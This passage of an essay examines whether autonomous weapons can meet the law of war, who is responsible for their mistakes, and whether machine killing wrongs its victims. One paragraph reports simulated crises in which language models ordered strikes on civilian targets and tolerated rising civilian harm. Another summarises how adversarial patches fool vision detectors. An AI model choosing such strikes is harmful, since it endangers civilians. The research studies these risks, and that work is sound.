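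The arithmetic applies to soldiers too. A patrol that mistook 2% of the town's civilians for fighters would pick out 198 of them. Base rates are a reason not to use either soldiers or machines to search a large population for a few fighters, though a swarm of drones can search many more people than a patrol can.

### Weighing civilian lives against a military gain

Noel Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition and aim that do the least harm once somebody has decided to strike. The US military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". In his example, a strike near a school with 200 children might kill 50 of them with such software, instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike near the school at all.

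Proportionality is harder to automate than distinction because programmers lack an agreed set of correct answers. A machine's classification of a target can usually be checked against a fact, such as whether the man by the road was planting a bomb. But experienced commanders can know all the facts of an attack and still disagree about whether the harm was excessive. A machine might learn the clear cases, such as killing 50 children to destroy one empty lorry, which nobody would defend, but no test could establish that it had judged the disputed cases correctly.

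Some armed forces are adopting large language models for planning, and these models can at least produce an answer to such questions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 chose military actions. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average harm score rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

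These were off-the-shelf models playing a game, and newer models have since surpassed them, so their breach rates are weak evidence of how a current military system would behave. The differences between their rates are more informative because, as Drinkall notes, an army that chooses one model over another is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept, perhaps without realising it.

### Noticing that circumstances have changed

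The rule on precautions may require an attack to be called off. An unsupervised weapon can do this only if it can detect that the facts differ from what its users believed. It also needs to detect when its own target recognition has become unreliable. Recent research is discouraging about both abilities.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports tests of software that identifies vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds up a picture of the ground as the radar moves. Across 40 classes of vehicle, the software was right 96.8% of the time in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% of the time in new ones. When the researchers blanked out the vehicles in familiar scenes, the software still named the missing vehicle correctly 63.3% of the time, 25 times the rate expected by chance, because it had partly learned to recognise the ground each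 vehicle stood on. When they removed the background instead, accuracy in new scenes was still only 30.8%.

These figures show that a high score on familiar terrain can depend on something other than the target, and an army may not find this out until it uses the weapon somewhere new. They do not mean that a weapon would hit the wrong thing three times out of four, because naming one of 40 classes is harder than telling a military vehicle from a civilian one, and the law doesn't require an attacker to know the exact model.

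An army can't solve this simply by buying the largest system or the one that scores best. *SULAND v2* (2026), a comparison of software that finds landmines in photographs, found that the detectors ranked differently outside the training conditions, and that larger models did not reliably hold up better than smaller ones.

It is also hard to tell how accurate a system is in the field, because nobody is there to check its answers. Some methods estimate accuracy from the detector's own outputs, but according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), they tend to overestimate a radar detector's performance when conditions change. The paper proposes a better estimate, so the problem may be solvable. Until it is solved, a commander who trusts the usual estimate risks being overconfident when the weapon operates in unfamiliar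 conditions.

Enemies will also try to deceive the weapon. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested patches, which are patterns designed to confuse vision software, on several models. Some of the tests used driving footage that the patches' designers had not used. On this unfamiliar footage, the patches' success rate against one model fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but the kind of failure changed. On the original data, nearly all of that model's failures were missed objects. On the new footage, most were objects that it put in the wrong place or took for something else, which a downstream system can't detect. More traditional detectors still mostly missed objects. Misidentifying an object is more dangerous in a weapon than missing one, because the weapon may attack a bus that it has mistaken for a target.

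None of this evidence comes from combat, and armed forces may have better systems that they keep secret. The figures also don't show how a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier would do in the same conditions, and the main defender of these weapons wants to compare machines with such soldiers.

### Ronald Arkin's case for the machine

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army paid for some of his research. He thinks a robot needs only to outperform people, and he doesn't expect it to be perfect.

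Arkin's first reason is that a robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot because waiting could cost him his life. A commander can let a robot wait and move closer, even if it gets shot. Arkin also notes that engineers can build robots without fear, anger or a wish for revenge. Robots also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He says this tendency may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

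The remaining reasons concern information. Robots could carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and could combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. A robot deployed with soldiers could also record what everyone did, and its presence might deter crimes.

Arkin backs this up with evidence of how soldiers behave. In a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

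If robots did better than this, fewer civilians would die. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin therefore suggested that there could even be a moral duty to use them, comparable to the duty Human Rights Watch has asserted to use precision-guided munitions in cities. But he expected success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow, well-bounded situations where robots worked alongside soldiers. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

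### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues designed software called the *ethical governor* to show how a robot might apply the law. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It gathers evidence about the target and its surroundings, turns this into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and runs a series of tests.

The governor first checks a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the orders for the mission. If any of them applies, the robot may not fire. It then checks a list of obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and at least one must apply. Finally, it searches through the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. In short, the robot fires only if

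*no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected harm is within the limit for this target.*

The limit comes from a table in which the designers scored military necessity from 1 to 5 and set the permissible level of collateral damage for each score. A target that scored 2 could justify low but not medium damage, and one that scored 5 could justify even high damage. The designers described these values as purely hypothetical.

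They tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, an armed drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery. In another, the drone detected a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor selected a bomb and a release point that spared both buildings, though anyone in the taxi might have died.

A person could override a refusal, but not easily. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, a companion program called the responsibility advisor would explain the refusal to the operator, require two people to approve using the weapon, and send a message to military lawyers for later review.

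### What the governor leaves out

The governor relies on other software for its evidence. In the cemetery test, the simulation identified the people as enemy soldiers and the place as a cemetery. Noel Sharkey objects that the governor cannot itself tell a combatant from a non-combatant and depends entirely on systems that somebody else has yet to develop. Arkin lists superior target discrimination among the "daunting problems remaining". So the governor shows how a robot might act on a correct description of the scene, but most of the recognition failures described above would happen before the robot had one.

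Its treatment of proportionality has a different weakness. The program can compare expected harm with a limit, but somebody has to set the limit and score the target. No agreed scale exists for either, and better sensors would not supply one. Arkin could rightly reply that commanders also lack a scale and have to decide anyway, and that a published table would at least be consistent. But a table drawn up beforehand has to cover situations that its writers never saw.

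Scholars also disagree about which soldiers a robot should be compared with. Arkin compares it with soldiers as they are, including the angry and badly trained ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini set a higher standard, that of a competent and conscientious soldier. Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, cited in *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), complain that the debate tends to play down human limitations, and Arkin's figures support them. But the soldier in the doorway is also the wrong comparison because an army that can send an autonomous robot can usually send a remotely controlled one, whose operator is in no danger and doesn't need to shoot first either. The argument from self-preservation therefore supports unmanned weapons, whether or not they are autonomous.

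Arkin's other advantages mostly don't require autonomy either. An army could use the sensors and software to advise a person. If the person and the machine make different mistakes, they may do better together than either would alone, as long as the person really checks the advice. The army could also fit the governor to a weapon that a human fires. The governor is useful mainly because it can block unlawful attacks, and blocking a furious soldier's unlawful shot would save the same civilians without the device choosing a target itself.

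Arkin's case is strongest where no such partnership is possible, because the enemy has jammed the link or the attack is too fast for anyone to follow. The choice may then be between an autonomous weapon, a cruder weapon such as an artillery barrage, and no attack. If the attack will happen anyway and the barrage would kill more civilians, the autonomous weapon could be the more humane choice, but that has to be shown for the particular weapon and place.

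### Whether legal judgement can be delegated

The philosopher Peter Asaro would object to letting a machine decide whom to kill even if it became more accurate than any soldier. In Amanda Sharkey's summary, he argues that the rules of war presuppose human agents and, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation. He concludes that people have a duty not to give an unsupervised machine the power to start an attack.

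Asaro is right that the law addresses people, but it doesn't follow that a person must carry out every step of the reasoning. Commanders already rely on satellite images and on software that predicts blast effects. If tests showed that a weapon identified rocket launchers more reliably than any analyst, a commander who relied on it as an instrument would seem to comply with the duty to verify.

A defender of Asaro could answer that those instruments inform a human decision, while an autonomous weapon replaces one. A commander may pass a decision to a subordinate because the subordinate also has legal duties, and a weapon has none. But this shows only that the commander keeps the duty, and the dispute is over whether he can fulfill it by setting careful limits before launch.

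The proportionality rule supports Asaro's argument more strongly. It depends on what the attacker expects, so some person must have formed an expectation. An officer can do that in advance for a weapon sent into an empty stretch of sea, but not for each strike by a large swarm over a city. The wording of the rule therefore seems to require human judgement, though not always at the moment of attack.

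Some campaigners make weaker legal claims than Asaro does. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which he helped to found, has long called for a human decision behind every use of lethal force. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* says that the group had declared a new principle and had not claimed that any body of law could prove it. Asaro himself wants states to add a prohibition to humanitarian law. This suggests that the current law is not clear enough, but it is not an admission that the law lacks a prohibition, because states sometimes write down rules that already bind them.

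Shany and Shereshevsky have a better argument for keeping a person involved, which holds even if the machine obeys the rules perfectly. The law of war permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but doesn't require them to. A soldier may spare an enemy who is half asleep, very young, or plainly no threat to anyone that day. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a commander who judges an attack lawful but still holds back because of what it would do to his own soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would systematically use as much force as the law allows.

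The governor illustrates their worry. It fires when an obligation applies and no prohibition does, so it turns what the law treats as a permission into something close to a duty. A programmer could add more prohibitions, for example against shooting anyone who is asleep, but this would produce only the kinds of restraint that somebody had thought of in advance. Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for their view in the general principles of humanitarian law and more in human rights law. But if an obedient machine really would save civilian lives, they still have to show why the freedom to spare someone matters more than those lives.

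### How far the objection depends on technology

The strength of the compliance argument depends mostly on the state of technology. Its claim about distinction would fail if a weapon could recognise surrender, wounds and direct participation in hostilities as reliably as a conscientious soldier, even in unfamiliar places and against people trying to fool it. Amanda Sharkey doubts that a machine will ever do this, because she thinks it would need empathy and a real understanding of social life. Arkin denies that a robot needs a human's full moral faculties. Noel Sharkey suspected in 2012 that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, but software has improved so much since then that forecasts from that time deserve little weight on either side.

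The argument also depends on where the weapon operates, and it already fails in some settings, such as defence against rockets, where the weapon does not have to recognise surrender. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, would allow full autonomy for some defensive systems that shoot only at objects. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, another critic, concedes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged.

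Progress in engineering would help less with proportionality, because better software wouldn't produce an agreed measure of excessive harm. Users can avoid the problem only by keeping the weapon away from civilians.

The two sides currently disagree less about the law than their rhetoric suggests. Arkin accepts that no one may use these weapons until they have demonstrated adequate distinction and proportionality. On the published evidence, weapons that hunt for people in towns have not done so. That is enough to rule them out today, but a ban based on this alone would no longer be justified if a weapon ever passed the test.

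## Who is responsible when no person chose the target

A weapon that recognised targets better than any soldier would still sometimes kill the wrong people. When a soldier does this, we can ask what he saw and why he fired, and a court can try him if his answers are bad enough. When an autonomous weapon does it, there may be nobody to question or put on trial. Some philosophers think this alone makes such weapons impermissible, however rarely they make mistakes.

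### Machines that keep learning

The idea began outside the debate about weapons, with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. The maker of a machine passes control to its user through the operating manual, which tells the user what the machine will do. Somebody who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

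A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operators on Earth never told it to go there, and the programmers can point out that their method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gained on Mars. The programmers can't promise to remove such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to take responsibility for them, and he calls this a *responsibility gap*.

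He thinks society can't do without the machines and will have to deal with the gap in its morality and its laws. He also notes that we already share the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, but this is easier to accept when a rover is lost than when a prisoner is killed.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the same idea to war and reaches a stronger conclusion. In numbered steps, his argument is:

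1. It is permissible to fight with a weapon only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the people who programmed the weapon, the commander who sent it into battle, and the weapon itself.
3. If the weapon is autonomous enough, it is unfair to hold the programmers responsible, because they could neither predict nor control its choices.
4. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible, because the commander's orders influenced the weapon's choices but did not determine them.
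5. We cannot hold the weapon responsible, because we cannot punish it.
6. So we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
7. Therefore, it is wrong to fight with it.

Sparrow words the first premise more broadly, to cover every enemy death, but wrongful deaths are the hard cases. He defends the premise mainly as a matter of respect. If nobody will answer for the decision to kill our enemies, he says, we treat them like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. He adds the practical point that nobody can prosecute a war crime without a culprit. He allows for occasional accidents, so a weapon fails his test only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for its casualties. He thinks anti-personnel mines fail it too.

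The fifth premise depends on what punishment is. Someone could dismantle a robot or give it electric shocks, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. If a robot could suffer like that, we would have to worry about its death as we do about a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

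Sparrow argues that a machine could be independent enough to excuse its commander without being responsible itself, and he gives child soldiers as an existing example. They choose whom to shoot, so their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to understand the moral weight of what they do.

The argument does not cover every autonomous weapon. Sparrow grants that a weapon whose behaviour is merely hard to predict is like long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He put the autonomous weapons of 2007 in this class, and the Harpy, with its fixed library of radar signals, seems to belong there too. A drone with a trained neural network is harder to classify, because its makers can stop it from learning during a mission but still can't tell from examining the network what it will do in a scene unlike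 any it has met.

Sparrow's argument also covers more than autonomous weapons. He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would, for some time, avoid the problem of who is responsible. But he describes a fighter pilot whose software marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the software is wrong and the pilot had no time to check, a version of the same question comes up even though a person fired.

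### Nine soldiers who had surrendered

In Sparrow's example, an intelligent aircraft deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) gives a more realistic version, in which a drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for lawful targets.

Suppose the drone's makers tested it on 2,000 staged surrenders and reported in the manual that it held its fire in all but two. A colonel sends the drone to patrol a valley for six hours and attack enemy soldiers. Nine of them have laid down their rifles and hung a white sheet from their lorry. Rain has made the sheet hang limp, which nobody had planned for, so the software mistakes it for camouflage netting and the drone kills all nine soldiers.

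The programmers knew that two tests had failed, but not that rain could cause a failure. They controlled the training and the tests, but not where the drone flew, and they intended it to spare people who surrender. Since they disclosed the failures, Sparrow would say that responsibility passed to whoever used the drone anyway. The answer would be different if they had tested the drone only in dry weather and had not disclosed that.

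The colonel knew that the drone would attack about one in every thousand surrendering groups, and she had no reason to expect a surrender that day. She decided whether to launch it, where it would operate and for how long, but not which people it attacked. She intended a lawful attack. If an intelligence officer had told her that morning that the enemy unit was about to surrender, sending the drone would have been reckless.

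The drone selected the target, so it was the immediate cause of the choice. But it had no concept of surrender and no desires, and punishing it would achieve nothing.

Sparrow's list omits at least one person, the official who approved the drone for service. That official knew the same test figure as the colonel and controlled whether, and in what conditions, the army could use the drone. The second premise is therefore too narrow. But adding people to the list doesn't refute the argument if each new person has an equally good excuse.

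Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what a machine of this kind does, but a human who had done the same would have been. If a careful pilot would also have mistaken the wet sheet for netting, we would call the deaths a terrible accident and blame nobody. The drone therefore creates a responsibility gap only when it makes a mistake for which we would have blamed a person.

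### Blame, guilt and compensation

Sparrow asks for both moral and legal responsibility, and Matthias mostly treats them as one. But there are several kinds of responsibility, and some can be present when others are absent.

| Kind | What it requires | In the case of the nine soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Someone acted wrongly and has no excuse | Fails if everyone took reasonable care |
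| Criminal guilt | Someone committed a crime with a guilty mind | Probably fails, since nobody meant to kill people who had surrendered |
| Command responsibility | A commander failed to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that she knew or should have known about | Fits badly, because a drone cannot commit a crime |
| State responsibility | The state's forces broke international law | Can hold without a guilty individual, but the state may deny any breach if its forces took every feasible precaution |
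| Compensation | A state or company has agreed, or has a duty, to pay | Can hold even if everything above it fails |

The United States has compensated people affected by a soldier's shooting rampage, even though he acted outside the chain of command and it could have disclaimed the act. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, cites the case of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and was charged by the army with seventeen murders. Bales was plainly guilty, but in the drone case the state might have to pay even though no individual is guilty.

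Himmelreich also separates blame from being *answerable*, which means having to explain one's decision and perhaps, he suggests, citing the philosopher Susanne Burri, to apologise for the harm. The colonel could owe the families an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. This comes close to what Sparrow says we owe the dead, a person who accepts responsibility for the decision and can give reasons for it. Sparrow's first premise may therefore require less than his fifth suggests, because if answerability is enough, the lack of anyone to punish matters less.

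Leveringhaus questions the first premise. On one view, whether a killing is permissible depends on the killer's intentions, but on another it depends on whether the victim was liable to be killed. Suppose a six-year-old picks up a pistol and shoots a gunman who is firing into a crowd. We can't hold the child responsible, but it is hard to say that the gunman has been wronged. So a killing can be permissible without a responsible killer. This helps the drone's defenders justify killing enemies who are still fighting, but not the nine, who by then were not liable to be killed. Anyone deciding whether to field a weapon must also consider such deaths.

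### The colonel's gamble

Himmelreich rejects the fourth premise. He agrees, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, and then asks what the commander controls. In his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that

- *if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and*
- *if she did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.*

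By this standard, the colonel did not control the deaths of the nine. If she had given the same order on a thousand similar days, with a group surrendering each time, the drone would have spared nearly every group. But she did control whether people who surrendered in that valley faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of being attacked, since they faced it only if she gave the order. Himmelreich argues that controlling the risk is enough to ground part of her responsibility, provided she was free not to launch.

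Leveringhaus argues similarly, but more bluntly, that the gap argument too easily excuses the people who deploy these weapons, because they know the weapons may do something unforeseen and use them anyway. Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a targeting decision is always morally flawed just because a machine made it. If she is right, we should ask about the drone, as we do about artillery, how big the risk was and whether it was worth taking.

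Responsibility depends partly on whether not knowing how a weapon will behave is an excuse. Matthias thinks it is. He doesn't think statistics solve the problem, since knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) disagrees in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*. He argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they deployed it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable.

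Miller is surely right that not knowing what a weapon will do is a reason not to launch it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, show the same thing with Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and people readily hold Kony responsible for the killings those children carried out. The children's immaturity doesn't excuse him, because it is part of what makes arming them wrong, much as a learner driver's inexperience makes it negligent to hand over the car keys and stay at home.

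But suppose a second colonel sends an identical drone with the same orders into the next valley, where nobody surrenders. Both colonels took the same risk, and if that risk was reasonable, neither is to blame, including the one whose drone killed nine people. So a wrongful death can have no wrongdoer even though someone is answerable for every launch. With human troops, there would often have been a wrongdoer lower in the chain of command, the soldier who chose to fire.

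### Whether the machine decides anything

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard argues that Sparrow's argument is incoherent because it requires a machine whose decisions are genuine enough to excuse the people behind it but not genuine enough to make the machine responsible. Robillard thinks the decisions were always ours. He writes in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us". The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) likewise holds that near-future weapons inherit their goals from us, so they can malfunction but can't commit war crimes.

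The charge of incoherence is too strong, because children make decisions for which they are not responsible. But Robillard can reply that the drone in the valley doesn't decide anything even in the way a child does, and that seems right for present weapons. Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only if a machine has something like ends of its own.

Even if humans, not machines, are responsible for a killing, we may be unable to say which humans. Hundreds of people made choices that shaped the drone that killed nine soldiers who had surrendered. One person picked the training pictures, another set the threshold for firing, and another booked the test range for a dry week. None of them decided to kill those soldiers.

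### Failures we already accept

Simpson and Müller admit that some deaths would be nobody's fault, and argue that this can be acceptable. They compare this to a bridge, which engineers build to withstand certain loads and weather. If the worst rain in 300 years brings it down, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build it stronger. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*.

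The malaria drug mefloquine gives some patients hallucinations. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations don't show that anything is wrong with the drug. The manufacturer may owe that patient compensation, but it isn't to blame if the drug is worth having and hallucinations stay within that rate.

Simpson and Müller would treat weapons the same way. Public authorities set the required reliability, engineers have to meet it, and commanders have to use the weapon only in the conditions it is approved for. Anyone who fails in this is to blame for the deaths that follow. If everyone does their part and the weapon still kills a civilian, no one is to blame, which they call a blameworthiness gap.

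Civilians on the other side never agreed to this, so Simpson and Müller add two conditions. The weapon must expose those civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Reducing total deaths is not enough. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11 but raises the risk fivefold for a million people. Those million could fairly object that they are being put in more danger to make everyone else safer. Simpson and Müller think some autonomous weapons could avoid this objection by making enemy civilians safer as well. The nine soldiers would need the same protection, since they had stopped fighting.

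This approach fits how we treat other dangerous technology, but compliance is hard to measure. Suppose the drone must attack no more than one surrendering group in 1,000, and it has encountered 200 such groups and attacked one. A drone that exactly met the standard would attack at least one group in 200 about 18% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), so one mistake is weak evidence that the drone falls short. Five mistakes would be strong evidence, but by then five groups of prisoners would be dead. An army would also have to investigate every strike to know the count, which is difficult if the weapon works without a data link, and restart the count after every software update.

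The comparison with an all-human force, like Arkin's comparison with soldiers, is too favorable to autonomous weapons if the army could have sent a remotely piloted drone instead.

### Responsibility in a group

Miller proposes that responsibility for a strike can be *collective*, meaning that individuals hold it jointly. In his example, a soldier sees a man digging and reports that he may be planting a bomb. Analysts confirm the report from drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for his or her own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the military chain of command for a solution.

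This works well when the members of the group share an aim and achieve it. The people behind our drone shared the aim of attacking enemy soldiers, but not of killing prisoners. If they are jointly to blame for the nine deaths, it must be for something they jointly failed to do, such as test the drone in the rain. Miller allows for joint omissions of this kind. But if each of them took all the care they should have, and no precaution was missed because it was nobody's job, they are not to blame as a group either.

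Miller's more useful suggestion concerns what institutions do beforehand. They can write new duties into people's jobs, and so create responsibilities that nobody had before. An army could make one named officer responsible for the range of test conditions, and require another to check before each launch whether the enemy is likely to surrender. Investigators would then know whose duty it had been to think about rain. Miller also thinks that a military unit could be criminally liable for a very bad outcome, with membership of the liable group limited to those who were jointly culpable and heavier penalties for commanders. (He would still prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop.)

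### A reason to ban, or to settle liability first

Sparrow anticipated the proposal to assign responsibility to the commander. He thinks it replaces an injustice to the victims with an injustice to the commander, who may face punishment for something she could not control. He is right about blame and punishment, because a regulation cannot make her guilty of a murder she didn't commit.

Some kinds of responsibility can fairly be assigned in advance. If the army tells a colonel beforehand that she will have to account for every strike, gives her the test results and lets her refuse to launch, it is fair to ask her to explain a strike afterwards. Similarly, a state that promises to pay for wrongful deaths without proof of fault is not treated unjustly when it has to pay.

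The responsibility gap is therefore mainly a reason to assign liability in advance. It becomes a reason not to use a weapon if nobody has assigned liability, or if nobody knows the risk well enough to accept it on other people's behalf. The second condition could rule out many uses, because a weapon that keeps learning in battle may have no stable failure rate, and a rate measured on one kind of terrain may not hold on another.

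Liability should fall on those who can reject the weapon or change the conditions of its use. If the state pays and no officer's career suffers, the people who approve and launch these weapons have little reason to be careful. Holding a junior operator liable for a failure they could not have prevented is unjust and doesn't make anyone safer.

None of this gives the families of the nine a guilty person. Himmelreich notes that John Danaher calls it a "retribution gap" when people want a wrongdoer punished and there isn't one. But the families of people killed by a stray shell can be in the same position. The drone's victims may have a further complaint, that a machine picked them out and no person did. That complaint would be about how they died, and naming someone responsible would not remove it.

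## Whether being killed by a machine's decision wrongs the victim

Suppose an autonomous weapon has none of the faults described so far. It never mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it doesn't fire on people who surrender, and a named officer answers for everything it does. It finds an enemy sentry and kills him instantly, hurting nobody else. He was a lawful target and liable to be killed. Has anyone wronged him?

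Many people feel that there is something wrong with being killed by a machine's decision. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that machines that can take lives without human involvement are morally repugnant. Leveringhaus distrusts such reactions, because people can be revolted by harmless things and feel nothing about serious wrongs. But several philosophers have offered arguments that would apply even to a perfect weapon.

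A killing might wrong even someone who is liable to be killed, because soldiers keep some claims about how their enemies kill them. States have banned blinding lasers, for example, and Leveringhaus thinks it would plainly be excessive to burn a soldier to death with a flamethrower when a single shot would stop him. But these examples involve cruel injuries, and the sentry suffered no more than he would have from a rifle shot. If his killing wronged him, it must have been for some other reason.

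### Four deaths on the same ridge

Suppose the sentry dies on the same morning in one of four ways, always quickly and always as a lawful target.

- **Shell:** A gunner several kilometres away fires at a map reference where scouts have reported enemy soldiers. He never sees the sentry.
- **Mine:** The sentry steps on a mine that enemy engineers laid the previous autumn.
- **Conscript:** A conscript sees the sentry through his rifle sight and shoots him. He has orders to shoot enemy soldiers, but he does it because he hates the sentry's people.
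- **Drone:** An officer launched an autonomous drone two hours ago to attack enemy soldiers on the ridge. It picks out the sentry and kills him.

Anyone who thinks the drone wrongs the sentry should either explain what it does to him that the other three don't, or accept that some of the others wrong him too.

### Treating a person as an object

The most common argument is that the drone treats the sentry as a thing. Amanda Sharkey collects several versions of it. Christof Heyns, who reported on these weapons to the UN in 2013 as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, later wrote that they reduce the target to an object to be destroyed, and that the target has no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Johnson and Axinn hold that letting a programmed machine decide to kill a human treats a rational being as an object. Asaro thinks we can't let an automated system make this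 decision if we want to preserve human dignity. Human Rights Watch has argued that an inanimate machine can't respect the value of a life or understand what its loss means.

Put together, the argument is roughly this:

1. A decision to kill wrongs the victim if whoever or whatever makes it cannot appreciate the value of the victim's life.
2. A machine cannot appreciate the value of anyone's life.
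3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, the machine makes the decision to kill that person.
4. So an autonomous weapon wrongs the people it selects.

If appreciating a life requires consciousness, the second premise holds for present machines. A drone has no life of its own to lose, so it can't know, as a gunner does, what losing one would be like. But this objection wouldn't apply to a conscious machine, if somebody built one.

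Leveringhaus disputes the third premise. The officer made what he calls the macro-choice, to kill enemy soldiers on the ridge, and the drone made only the micro-choice of which ones to kill. A gunner who fires a shell doesn't make the micro-choice either, since the shell kills whoever happens to be near the point of impact. In both cases the sentry died because he was an enemy soldier who happened to be there, and few people think the gunner violated his dignity.

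Unlike a shell, the drone compares the sentry with a description and attacks him because he fits it. But riflemen also pick targets by their uniforms. If dying because he matched a description demeans the sentry, then most soldiers who shoot at strangers demean them in the same way.

The first premise has a different problem, which is that it is ambiguous. It could mean that the killer must actually think about the value of the victim's life, or only that the killer must be able to. If actual thought is necessary, a great deal of ordinary warfare would also be wrong. Leveringhaus gives the example of NATO's bomber pilots in the Kosovo war, who flew at 15,000 feet, dropped their bombs on coordinates they were given and never saw the people below. The conscript also fails this test, because although he sees the sentry clearly, he thinks the sentry's life is worthless.

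If having the ability is enough, the conscript meets the standard and the drone doesn't, as critics of autonomous weapons want. But it is strange that an ability the conscript never uses should make the sentry's death any better. The most natural explanation is that the conscript might have used it and held his fire. This is a good reason, but it belongs to the argument from mercy discussed below, which doesn't need the idea of treating someone as an object.

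Immanuel Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means doesn't support the argument either. An air force that bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender uses them as a means. If it bombs a munitions factory and some of the neighbours die, it doesn't use them, because the raid would have worked just as well without their deaths. Sending a drone to terrorise civilians would also use them, but so would sending a piloted bomber. The officer who sends a drone against the sentry mainly wants him out of the way. Even if this did count as using him, Leveringhaus argues, soldiers have much less protection against such use than civilians do.

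### What "dignity" adds

Much of this debate is about human dignity, a term that several critics think does more harm than good. One difficulty is that it has more than one meaning. Prisoners in a concentration camp kept the dignity that every human being has, yet we also say that the guards robbed them of their dignity. Amanda Sharkey resolves the paradox by distinguishing a dignity that nobody can lose from kinds that humiliation can damage. The drone can't take away the sentry's dignity in the first sense, so the objection must be that the killing fails to respect that dignity, which again raises the question of what respect requires.

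The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher would reserve the word "dignity" for individuals and a short list of basic rights, including rights to a minimum of freedom and relief from suffering, and rights not to be severely humiliated or used merely for other people's ends. On this view, civilians who live under the weapons have the strongest complaint, because they can't leave and their dread may be severe enough to compare with torture. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. A sentry who knew what war involved and died before he noticed anything has hardly any complaint.

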